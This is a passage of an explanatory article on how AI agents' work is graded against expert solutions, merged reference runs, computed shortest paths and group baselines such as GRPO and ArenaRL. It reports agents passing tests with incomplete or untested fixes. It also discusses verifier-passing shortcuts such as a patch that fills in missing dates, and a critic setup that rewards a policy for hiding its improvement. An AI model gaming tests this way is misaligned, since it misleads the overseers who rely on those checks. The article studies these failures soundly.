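| Combining four numbers to make 24 (1.5-billion-parameter model) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (7-billion-parameter model) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem (7-billion-parameter model) | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

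GPT-5 judged the poems. When Cai and colleagues tested a critic that saw only one answer at a time, accuracy with a small model on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. This fits the idea that quality is easier to judge by comparison, but each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the evidence isn't strong.

A critic may also learn to tell the expert from the agent by style, such as shorter sentences or differently formatted equations. To reduce this risk, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the agent's reasoning as good, like the expert's, if it reaches the same final answer, and as bad otherwise. They also insert errors into expert reasoning to create bad examples in the expert's style. Style is then a much less useful clue, because the good and bad examples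 both include both styles.

They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning on three models and three datasets. It did better in seven of the nine combinations, if we take the best of three versions of the reward for each. The versions differ in how often the critic scores the reasoning. A single score at the end usually worked best. For one model on school mathematics, it gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for scoring every token and 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

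Frequent scores were more useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into each correct solution and looked for the largest drop in the critic's score. With the best critic, the largest drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Unlike the search for a first difference, this method doesn't require a reference solution to the same problem, because the critic has already learned from other problems. It isn't yet clear whether it would work for poor strategic choices, which are less abrupt than a wrong number.

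Their labels can also be wrong. Poor reasoning that happens to reach the expert's answer counts as good, and a correct answer counts as bad if the expert is wrong. The approach also needs final answers that are easy to compare. Pipelines can be hard to compare because two that work may have little code in common.

### Does seeing the reference make a judge more accurate?

A model that judges an attempt against an expert's solution usually sees that solution while grading. This could help the judge notice what's missing or lead it to treat every difference as a fault. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 3,808 tasks in which an agent has to plan a series of tool calls. Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard wording, and the hard wording is vaguer but has the same correct series of calls. Five models attempted the tasks, and six judge models graded each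 attempt with and without the reference.

The judges gave each attempt a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: the choice of tools, the parameters, the order of the calls and how fully the calls covered the request. A program marked the same criteria by comparing the attempt with the reference. Agreement is 100% if a judge's marks equal the program's, and falls in proportion to the average gap between them.

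Agreement fell as the wording got harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no reference. This suggests that references are most useful on hard tasks. But on average, seeing the reference raised agreement only for some judges. It rose from 85.6% to 89.1% for QwQ-32B, but fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard wordings, though, the reference raised GPT-5.4's agreement for four of the five models it graded.

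(Part of the difficulty effect may come from the instructions. Without a reference, the prompt told judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement on hard tasks by up to 5.6 points for the weakest models' attempts, though by no more than 1 point for the three strongest.)

To find out why Gemini did worse, Verma and colleagues gave it the reference for a different task. If Gemini had been comparing the calls carefully, it should have marked almost everything wrong and agreement should have fallen sharply, but agreement stayed within 1.8 points of its level with the correct reference. They conclude that Gemini anchors on any reference, regardless of content. It might be more accurate to say that having a reference changed how Gemini graded, since the content seems to have made little difference. QwQ-32B graded about as well with the wrong reference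 as with none, so it apparently ignored a reference that made no sense.

In one of their examples, a user asks how fast bacteria are growing in a piece of cheese, what storage temperature is safe, and what the shelf life is at that temperature. The agent left out the call that calculates the shelf life. When Gemini was shown the reference, which included this call, it gave the agent full marks for the order of its calls. Without the reference, Gemini gave half marks, but it did so because of a call it considered redundant, not because of the missing one. So a reference can make a judge too lenient as well as too strict.

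These results don't show whether a reference makes judges fairer to other valid strategies, because the program itself marks attempts by how well they match one correct series of calls. In another example, an agent has to calculate how unusual a purchase is, once from its time and once from its amount, then combine the two results. The first two calculations can be done in either order. The agent did them in the opposite order to the reference, so only the last call was in the same position, and the program gave it 0.33 for order. QwQ-32B gave it 1, which is surely reasonable, but the benchmark counts this as a disagreement. A drop in agreement could therefore mean that a judge has become less accurate or more willing to accept alternatives.

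A human check helps only a little. Annotators reviewed 120 hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks, but they saw the reference and those marks before giving their opinion, so they may have anchored on them too. Only one person reviewed each task. The comparison of judges with these human verdicts covers only the condition with the reference, so it can't show whether the judges would have been closer to human opinion without the reference.

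Research on marking students' work provides a more independent standard. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared the marks of five language models with those of human markers. They measured how close the marks were and, separately, whether the models ranked the answers in the same order as people did. The two results can differ. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives those marks in reverse order gets the average and spread right but ranks the essays backwards.

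For structured physics questions, giving the models the official solution made their marks more accurate and improved their ranking of the attempts. A false solution made the marks less accurate, which shows that the models relied on the solution they were given, but it left the ranking intact. As with the choice of baseline, an error in the reference solution matters less if the grades are used only to compare attempts than if an attempt has to reach a fixed mark.

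The results were different for essays. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models marked sample essays as a guide, the models' average mark came close to the human average, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models seem to have learned what marks to give but not which essays deserved them. Human markers also disagree about essays, which limits what any comparison with them can show.

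A strategy for an open-ended task is probably more like an essay than a structured question, since many different strategies can be good and there is no official solution. If so, showing a judge one expert's log may make its grades look well calibrated without helping it choose the better strategy. An easy precaution is to repeat the grading with a deliberately wrong reference. If the grades barely change, the judge is making little use of the reference, and if good attempts now get bad grades, it is relying on the reference too much.

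### When the agent is better than the expert

All of this assumes that the expert's solution is a good target, which is no longer a safe assumption in some areas of AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task. This is a demanding comparison because the best attempt can come from a different expert each time.

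Suppose an expert answered a research question with ten experiments, and an agent reached the same conclusion with four of them. Xia and colleagues' agreement score would give the agent 4/10 × 4/4 = 0.40, but it would give 1 to an agent that copied all ten. The score would therefore reward running six experiments that weren't needed to reach the conclusion.

Not every use of an expert's solution has this problem to the same degree. Here is what happens to an attempt that succeeds by a better route than the expert's:

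| Method | Treatment of a successful attempt by a better route |
|---|---|
| Trajectory coverage (Hu and colleagues) | Fails to match, although the answer still counts as correct |
| First difference (Jiang and colleagues) | No penalty, because the method compares only failed attempts with the reference |
| Higher of two plan scores (Xia and colleagues) | No penalty from the path reward if the evaluator recognises that the agent's plan is good |
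| Critic that picks out the expert (Cai and colleagues) | Loses reward if the critic can tell that the answer isn't the expert's |
| Critic trained on matching answers (Fanconi and colleagues) | Counts as a good example if the final answer matches the expert's |

The critic that tells the expert's answer from the policy's is instructed to choose the better one but rewarded for choosing the expert's. The two choices are the same while the expert's answers are better. Once the policy's answers are recognisably better, the critic gets more reward for choosing the worse answer, and the policy gets more reward if its improvement is hard to see.

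The same problem affects tests of judgement. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The main measure is how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers, who would agree with the benchmark's choices an estimated 77% of the time. Using expert preferences makes sense when there is no result to check, but a model that saw a flaw the researchers had missed would lose a mark, so the benchmark can't identify a model with better judgement than theirs.

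*TasteVal* can show that a model is better because it compares what the attempts achieved. The expert's result is a baseline the agent can exceed, and it remains useful even if nobody should copy the expert's method. But a ratio of 2.3 doesn't show which decisions saved the compute. Finding that out still requires comparing the attempts themselves or asking an expert to continue from a point the agent reached.

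An expert who isn't the best can still be worth imitating at first. If the pipeline agent learned to rewrite the module as well as the engineer does, its success rate would rise from 35% to 60%. But rewarding the agent for matching the engineer will also discourage it from tracing the fault. If the reward is for the result instead, training can continue towards 80%, because tracing still scores higher than the engineer's rewrite.

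## What can replace a single reference path?

The engineer's log records one way to repair the pipeline, and a judge that checks for that path will penalise every other valid repair. Annotators for *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reviewed agents' plans by hand and found 54 that were correct but differed from the reference.

One can tell the judge to overlook such differences, as the benchmark does by instructing it to assess whether a plan would work and not to treat leaving the reference path as an error in itself. With these instructions, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on 92.6% of the 54 plans, close to its overall agreement rate. But the judge has to work out for itself what would succeed, and some judges anchor on a reference regardless of what it contains.

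A more direct remedy is to collect every valid path. *Beyond the Final Answer* calls this prohibitively expensive, and it is also unclear which paths count as different. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a set of tasks with geographic data, notes that valid paths can order independent steps differently or use interchangeable operations, and it leaves the definition of equivalence to future work. It therefore grades agents on their output and uses closeness to the reference path only for diagnosis. The two measures can differ widely. Agents carried out 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks.

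To avoid writing out every path, you can mainly do one of two things: merge several successful runs into a single reference, or calculate the shortest possible solution and compare its number of actions with the agent's.

### Merging several successful runs

Sahoo and colleagues built merged references for coding agents. They collected 2,614 runs in which eight language models, none of them current, tried to resolve 60 real software issues with the same agent software. They judged each fix by whether it passed a test suite.

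The AgentLens system first labels every action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). The same command can serve different purposes, so the label depends on what the agent has already done. Opening a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has edited that file. To test these rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules matched 93.8% of those labels.

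AgentLens then merges passing runs of the same task into a *prefix tree*, in which runs share a stem as long as their actions are equivalent and then branch. If two pipeline runs both read the error message and open the log, those steps form a single stem. The tree splits into two branches when one run fills in a default date and the other opens the upstream records. Each path from the start to an end is one known solution.

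Two actions are equivalent if they have identical content, concern the same function or class, or read or edit line ranges that overlap by at least 30%. Two search commands are also equivalent if they share more than half of their words, even if the agents used different search tools.

Sahoo and colleagues merged five runs per task into a tree. Using fewer runs leaves out more valid strategies, while using more makes the tree permissive and sometimes too large to score. They never include the run being scored in its own reference, because it would match itself perfectly. The reference can still contain other runs by the same model, which helps that model slightly. Excluding those runs lowered the scores of seven of the eight models, by up to 3.8 points out of 100.

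The comparison rests on four signals:

- **Alignment:** how well the run's actions match the best-fitting route in the tree, in roughly the right order.
- **Coverage:** the share of the tree's actions that also appear in the run, in any order.
- **Timing:** how closely the mix of exploration, implementation and verification resembles the reference's mix in the early, middle and late thirds of the run.
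- **Coherence:** how steadily the run moves forward, without going back or blindly retrying.

Coherence doesn't depend on the reference at all. It is

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{n_{\text{forward}}}{n_{\text{forward}} + n_{\text{back}}} \times \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)$$

where $n_{\text{forward}}$ counts moves such as exploration to implementation, $n_{\text{back}}$ counts moves such as verification to exploration, and $r$ is the number of blind retries among $n$ transitions. Suppose the pipeline agent makes ten patches, and each time reads the error, edits a line and runs the pipeline again. It moves forward 20 times and back 9 times, so its coherence is 20/29 = 0.69 if none of the edits is a blind retry. An agent that reads upstream records for a long time, makes one repair and tests it scores 1. This signal can therefore favour tracing even if nobody has ever traced the fault before.

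Sahoo and colleagues use these signals to calculate a prediction score and a quality score, each out of 100. They chose the prediction score's weights to best separate passing from failing runs in 278 pilot runs. The quality score uses different weights, includes some further comparisons of the stages, and adds 10 points if the run passed. A passing run with a quality score below 47 counts as a "Lucky" pass. This cut-off is the prediction score that best separated passes from fails in the pilot, rounded up.

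### How many passes had a weak process?

Only 47 of the 60 tasks had the five passing runs required for a reference. Those 47 tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed, and 122 of those passes (10.7%) were Lucky. In 42 of the Lucky passes, the agent kept trying things until something worked. In another 41, it made an incomplete fix that the tests didn't catch, and in 19, it made a quick edit and never tested it. In one extreme case, GPT-4.1 took 100 steps on a one-line fix, 57 of them after the tests had passed.

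The models differed widely, and all eight changed rank when ordered by the quality of their passing runs instead of by how often they passed:

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate (rank) | Quality of passing runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
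| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

GPT-4o rises from last to third. The quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it solved only the easy tasks.

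It's less clear that a Lucky pass was lucky, meaning that the same approach would usually fail. Claude Opus 4.6 made 17 of the 19 quick, untested edits. That may be a bad habit, but a model that can reliably spot the faulty line doesn't need luck to fix it. Settling this would require repeating each approach and counting how often it worked. Sahoo and colleagues also haven't tested whether an agent trained on the high-quality passes does better than one trained on a random selection of passes.

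### What a merged reference inherits from its runs

Agents rarely solved the 13 tasks without a reference, so the results describe tasks that agents solved fairly often. The hardest tasks also tend to lack a reference when agents produce their own.

A habit that the merged runs share also becomes part of the standard. AgentLens doesn't count an action as waste if it already appears in the reference. An earlier method by some of the same researchers shows how this can happen. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, merge between two and ten passing runs and treat a state as essential if every route to the end goes through it. In their example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in two of three runs, so the method correctly treats it as optional. Had it appeared in all three, the method would have required it.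 (With a reference built from three runs, the method sorted 25 others into passes and fails without error, but they all came from one artificial scenario.)

Weak runs can get into the reference too. At least one Lucky pass was available for merging in 30 of the 47 tasks. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references without Lucky passes, the Lucky rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2%, with the scored model's own runs excluded in both cases. The effect is small, but it could be larger for an agent with one dominant habit. In the pipeline example, 27 of the 35 passing runs patch symptoms. If AgentLens scored a tracing run against five of the other 34 passes, chosen at random, there would be a 29% chance that all five were patching runs.

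So merging reduces the original problem without removing it. Of the 122 Lucky passes, 15 were valid solutions that differed from the reference, and the Lucky pass rate without them is 9.4%. In one of the 15, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but got a quality score of only 37 because its run covered 11.3% of the reference. About 53% of passing runs were coherent but matched the tree poorly. AgentLens rated most of these as solid because alignment and coverage are only part of the score. *ElderBench* (2026), which merges human demonstrations to test phone agents for older adults, is stricter and accepts an action only if the merged demonstrations contain a matching one at that point.

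Tuning sets the weights in the prediction score to reward whatever distinguishes passing runs from failing ones, and it also sets the Lucky cut-off. But the test suite already shows which runs passed. A low score for a passing run could mean that the process was poor or that the prediction was wrong, and agreement with the tests can't distinguish between the two.

Comparing each run separately with every available passing run, and keeping the best match, predicted passing better than AgentLens's merged tree. It scored a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen fail 80.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for AgentLens. The argument for the tree is that its feedback is more useful, because it can show the step at which a run left all the known solutions, while the best match gives only a score.

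A merged reference doesn't require any successful runs. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of them (four out of six). Compared with graphs drawn by experts, the merged reference had 84.0% precision and 81.9% recall for the required operations. This method would also work for the 13 unsolved or rarely solved tasks, but a majority vote favours the steps the model usually thinks of. If four of six plans included filling in missing dates, that would become a milestone for the pipeline.

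### Computing the shortest solution

A merged reference can show that a path works, but not that no better path exists. *DetourBench* (2026) proves that there is no better path, for a narrow meaning of "better", by restricting tasks enough that a program can search every possibility. Its agents look through records to reach a decision, such as which freight plan to approve. They can see only what they have discovered so far, but they can open any discovered record directly from anywhere. Each access counts as one step.

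The search starts from the initial situation and lists every situation the agent could reach with one access, then with two, and so on until one of them is a success. A situation consists of the records opened so far, the credentials acquired, and whether the task has ended. Because the search covers all shorter routes first, the first success it finds uses the minimum number of accesses, $L$. The search also produces a route of that length, which the benchmark replays as a check.

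For a successful run that used $C$ accesses, *attainment* is

$$A = \frac{L}{C}$$

If the shortest solution takes 12 accesses and the agent uses 15, its attainment is 12/15 = 0.80. An agent gets full marks for any solution of minimum length, whatever route it takes. Agents have a budget of 1.5 times the minimum, 18 here, so a successful run can't score much below two thirds, and differences between models will look small.

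For a failed run, the same search can start from where the agent stopped. The *residual work* $R$ is the smallest number of further accesses that would have led to success. From this, the benchmark calculates progress and excess:

$$\text{progress} = 1 - \frac{R}{L} \qquad \text{excess} = \frac{C + R - L}{L}$$

Suppose $L$ is 12. An agent that gives up after 11 accesses, one short of success, has a progress of 0.92 and an excess of 0. An agent that uses its whole budget of 18 and is still three accesses short of success has a progress of 0.75 and an excess of 0.75. A verifier would fail both, but the first agent only needed to continue, while the second made many unnecessary accesses. An irreversible wrong decision makes success impossible, so the benchmark records it separately.

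Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, for a total of 375 runs:

| Model | Success rate | Average attainment in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM succeeded least often but ranked third in attainment. It also ranked third on the 13 tasks that all five models solved, so succeeding on different tasks doesn't fully explain its rank. DeepSeek and Qwen are too close to rank.

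Every model solved eight of the tasks on all three attempts, yet their costs differed. In a software task with a minimum of 15, Claude used 17.0 accesses on average and GLM used 21.7. Neither repeated an access or made an invalid one. GLM's extra accesses went on valid but irrelevant records, which a simple check for repetition would miss. (The benchmark's creators chose most of the tasks partly because they separated the models in some way, so the results can't show how common such differences are.)

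Of the 99 failed runs, 95 ran out of budget, and half of those were within three accesses of the goal. On the freight task, two failed runs gave up one access short of the goal, three ran out of budget with progress of 0.85 to 0.95, and one chose the wrong plan and could not reverse it.

### A reference with perfect hindsight

The search knows the whole environment, while the agent has to discover it. Suppose the shortest pipeline repair takes 12 accesses, including one to open the upstream program that corrupts the dates. Suppose also that four programs look equally suspicious. The computed solution opens the right one immediately. A faultless agent may have to open up to three others first, so it will use between 12 and 15 accesses and average an attainment of about 0.90. The 0.80 in the earlier example could come from bad luck rather than bad planning.

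*DetourBench* partly prevents the computed solution from using its knowledge of the answer to skip the investigation. The agent must open the relevant evidence before it can take the final action, and the computed solution must meet the same requirement. *DetourBench* checked this by deleting each of the 314 records and other items on the shortest routes. In 309 cases, the goal became unreachable.

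But they concede that the computed solution can still pick the right candidate first among several that look alike. They don't subtract this advantage, and they say the excess doesn't show that any particular access was unreasonable. The deletion test shows only that the environment's rules require a record, not that the record's content matters to the decision. Only four tasks come with a test in which changing the facts changes the correct decision.

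One of their experiments shows how much attainment depends on what the agent knows. They gave four models two versions of 40 problems, identical except that one version included a sentence mentioning a useful view of the records. The view was available in both versions, so the minimum was the same. Without the sentence, the success rate was 41 percentage points lower. Among matched runs that succeeded in both versions, average attainment fell from 0.763 to 0.637. A low score can therefore result from missing clues as well as from poor use of the clues given.

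A fairer standard would be the best that an agent could do with the information it has. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) computes this for a small problem in which one of several boxes holds a prize and the agent knows only the probabilities. It can commit to a box, or first check the likeliest one, but each check multiplies the eventual reward by $\gamma$, a number below 1. If $q$ is the probability that the likeliest box $i$ in the remaining set $S$ holds the prize, the value of the best policy is

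$$V(S) = \max\big\{\,q,\;\; \gamma\,[\,q + (1-q)\,V(S \setminus \{i\})\,]\,\big\}$$

and it is 1 when only one box remains. With four equally likely boxes and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to keep checking until the location is certain, which has a value of 0.79. Someone who already knew the location would get 1. Measuring regret from 0.79 would not charge the agent for information it couldn't have had.

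Someone has to supply the probabilities, because a real pipeline doesn't come with one for each suspicious program. But they aren't always necessary. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) calculates the fewest queries a solver needs to discover a hidden rule. For a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same amount, one query is enough.

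If no optimum is available, a simple explorer can provide a rough standard. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) uses one in a game where an agent searches connected rooms for a coin. The paper treats a planner with the full map as an upper bound that isn't directly comparable with the agents. Its simple explorer always heads for the nearest room it has seen but not visited. All the language-model methods needed fewer attempts than the explorer. The comparison is fair because the explorer has no more information than they do, but the standard is low.

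### Sets of paths checked by hand

For small tasks, people can list the valid paths. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) does this for 14 simulated worlds with about ten tasks each. For every task, it provides a hand-checked diagram of the possible states and the calls allowed in each, along with a set of "golden" paths that contain no loops or harmful calls.

The agent's score is its similarity to the closest golden path. If $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one path into the other, and the paths have lengths $m$ and $n$, then

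$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2d}{m + n + d}$$

If the golden path is A, B, C, an agent that calls A, B, X, C scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Before the comparison, the method removes calls that change nothing, so extra reading doesn't lower the score.

Comparing strategies can reveal faults that don't show in the result. One task asks the agent to check whether a rule is part of the terms of service and, if so, to enforce it. Some agents enforced the rule without checking. Across the legal compliance tasks, the final state was correct every time, but average similarity was only 0.41.

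Even a hand-checked set of reference paths can be too narrow. Michelakis and colleagues found that an agent's path may be closer to a valid path outside the set than to any path in it. They therefore generate extra references by deleting each harmful call from the agent's path or replacing it with a harmless read. For one small model, this raised average similarity from 0.460 to 0.649.

Their efficiency measure shows why a proven minimum is useful. It finds the longest golden path that is no longer than the agent's own run and divides its length by the number of calls the agent made. Suppose the golden paths have 12 and 20 calls. An agent that makes 19 calls scores 12/19 = 0.63. If it wastes one more call, the reference switches to the longer path and the score rises to 20/20 = 1. With a fixed minimum of 12, attainment would instead fall from 0.63 to 0.60. An agent that finds a valid route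 of 10 calls gets no efficiency score, because neither golden path is that short. It is reasonable to let the reference vary, since an agent shouldn't lose marks for choosing a legitimate strategy that takes longer. But this measure uses only length, so it can't distinguish an agent that chose the longer strategy from one that wandered off the shorter one.

### Why exact minimums need small, closed environments

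The search in *DetourBench* has to track which records the agent has opened, and each additional record can double the number of possible combinations. If an agent could open 30 records in any order, there would be more than a billion combinations. Prerequisites rule out most of them in the benchmark's tasks, which have 16 to 62 records and other items. The largest search generated 13,541 situations and took about a quarter of a second, but *DetourBench* warns that this doesn't show how the search would perform on much larger tasks.

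The environment must also be closed, with a finite list of actions, predictable effects and a precise definition of success. A coding agent can write any text into any file, so there is no finite list of actions to search. Counting accesses also ignores how long each action takes. Reading a log and rerunning the whole pipeline would both count as one access, although the rerun might take an hour.

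The shortest solution is also only as good as the definition of success. Even if a program could search every possible repair of the pipeline, the shortest one that passed the verifier might be a single line that fills in today's date wherever the date is missing. *DetourBench* prevents this kind of shortcut by making the evidence a prerequisite for the final action, which is possible because it defines the rules of its environment. A company's pipeline has no such rules, so an agent can apply a patch without opening the upstream records.

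## How can an agent's attempts be graded against one another?

Developers can have an agent try the same task several times, then score each attempt relative to the others. This works even without an expert to provide a solution or a closed environment in which to find the shortest one. Developers often train language models this way, partly because the attempts' scores provide a baseline, so they don't have to train a second model to estimate values.

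### Subtracting the group's average

The best-known version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. If attempt $i$ has the result $R_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average result and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread. The *leave-one-out* version subtracts the average of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the spread. In a group of $K$ attempts, the score is

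$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use this version to train coding agents.

Suppose the agent tries to repair the pipeline eight times and succeeds three times. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. A success has two successes among the seven other attempts, while a failure has three, so the scores are:

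| Scoring method | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Result minus group average | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.71 | −0.43 |
| Result minus best of the group | 0 | −1 |

A leave-one-out score is the plain difference from the group average multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, here 8/7, so choosing between the two affects only the size of the update. Dividing by the spread matters more, because it gives extra weight to rare successes on hard tasks and rare failures on easy ones. If four of the eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success +1. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65, compared with +0.88 without the division. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that some implementations leave the division out.

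With eight attempts, the group average is a rough estimate of the agent's true success rate. For an agent that succeeds 35% of the time, the estimate is typically off by about 0.17.

### Why not compare with the best attempt?

The average may seem a low standard when the group contains a better result. Subtracting the best result from each attempt's result instead would show how far that attempt fell short of what the agent has just achieved. This shortfall is close to the idea of regret.

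One problem with grading against the best attempt is that the best of several attempts is nearly always a success. At a 35% success rate, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1 - 0.65^8$, or 97%. A success scores 0, because it equals the best result, and a failure almost always scores −1. The agent therefore gets no credit for succeeding and learns only by moving away from failures. With pass/fail results, tracing, the better strategy, still scores higher on average, at −0.19 compared with −0.67 for patching, a gap of nearly 0.50. But the updates are noisier than with leave-one-out. The average squared score, a rough guide to the noise, is 0.62, compared with 0.26 for leave-one-out.

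When results can take more than two values, this baseline can favour the wrong strategy altogether. To see why, consider what a baseline $b$ adds to the expected update. Training pushes the policy in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$, which makes trajectory $\tau$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the trajectory's score. If $b$ is the same for every trajectory, its total contribution is

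$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau) = b\, \nabla \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. But if $b$ depends on the result of $\tau$ itself, it can't come out of the sum, and the baseline can add a push of its own. The group average does include the attempt's own result, but this only shrinks the update to 7/8 of its size. The best of the group can do more damage.

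Suppose the verifier gives partial credit for the share of sales records that the repaired pipeline loads correctly. With patching, the pipeline always loads half of them correctly. With tracing, it loads all of them correctly 60% of the time and none otherwise, so tracing averages 0.60. The agent patches in 90% of its attempts and makes its attempts in groups of eight.

| Strategy | Average result | Average score against the best of the group | Average score against the best of the others |
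|---|---|---|---|
| Patch symptoms | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Trace the root cause | 0.60 | −0.27 | −0.08 |

If the baseline is the best of all eight attempts, a tracing attempt that loads every record while the other seven load half is compared with itself, so it scores 0 instead of +0.50. Failed tracing attempts still get their full negative scores, so training would push the agent towards patching, even though tracing is better. Using the best of the *other* attempts as the baseline removes this bias for the same reason that leave-one-out works, but most scores are still negative.

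The best attempt can still be a useful standard for a person reviewing a group, who may well want to know how far each attempt fell short of it. But its score is a poor number to subtract from each attempt's score in training.

### Groups that all pass or all fail

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every score is 0 − 0 = 0. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every score is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent learns nothing from either group.

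On the pipeline task, all eight attempts fail only 3% of the time. But on a task with a 5% success rate, all eight fail 66% of the time, and on a task with a 95% success rate, all eight pass just as often. As training goes on, the agent learns to pass more tasks on every attempt, so fewer groups of attempts have mixed results. Niu and colleagues found that the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40% late in GRPO training.

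A method called DAPO discards groups whose attempts all get the same score, but this requires more compute and throws away information. Among eight failed repairs, one attempt may have traced the fault and run out of steps just before fixing it, while the others never looked upstream. The verifier gives them all 0. Someone who reads the attempts could tell them apart, which is a good reason to add a judge.

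### Why separate scores bunch together

A judge is also the obvious option when there is no verifier, as with a travel plan or a research report. The usual approach is to score each attempt separately with a language model and feed the scores into GRPO. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this stops working as the agent improves.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a better agent's attempts resemble one another, so the judge gives nearly all of them similar scores, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Judges are also noisy, giving the same attempt a different score when they grade it again. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly scored the attempts at one example task, this noise was about as large as the differences between the attempts' scores.

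GRPO makes this problem worse because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. If a group has two attempts that score 0.85 and 0.86, they get −1 and +1 after the division, exactly as they would with scores of 0.10 and 0.90. If the gap of 0.01 was noise, the agent is trained on that noise as strongly as it would be on a real difference.

### Ranking by tournament

ArenaRL has a judge model compare two attempts at a time. The judge reads the reasoning, tool calls and final answer of both attempts and gives each a score. It then repeats this with the order swapped, and ArenaRL adds each attempt's two scores.

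Comparing every pair, a round robin, takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons for $N$ attempts. That is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16. A knockout tournament takes only $N-1$, but with a random draw the two best attempts may meet in the first round, and one of them then ends up in the bottom half. ArenaRL therefore seeds the draw, as a tennis tournament does:

1. The agent produces one attempt, the anchor, by always choosing the likeliest next token. It produces the others with some randomness.
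2. The judge compares each of the others with the anchor. This takes $N-1$ comparisons and gives a provisional ranking.
3. The attempts play a knockout tournament in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on. This takes another $N-1$ comparisons.
4. Attempts that survive longer rank higher. Average scores from earlier comparisons separate those that go out in the same round.

The total is $2N-2$ comparisons, or 14 for eight attempts and 30 for 16. The best attempt gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between. The rest of the calculation is the same as in GRPO.

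Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning with several tournament formats. They measured how often two judge models preferred its work to a fixed reference produced by stronger models, leaving out ties:

| Format, with groups of eight | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
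| Double elimination with a random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did about as well as the round robin while using half as many comparisons. With only 250 test tasks, gaps of two or three points between formats could easily be due to chance, but the gain over the starting model is much too large to be explained that way.

The win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of two to 41.8% with groups of 16, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before training. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. These figures count only the tasks on which the model produced a valid answer. ArenaRL did so on 99% of tasks and GRPO on 17%.

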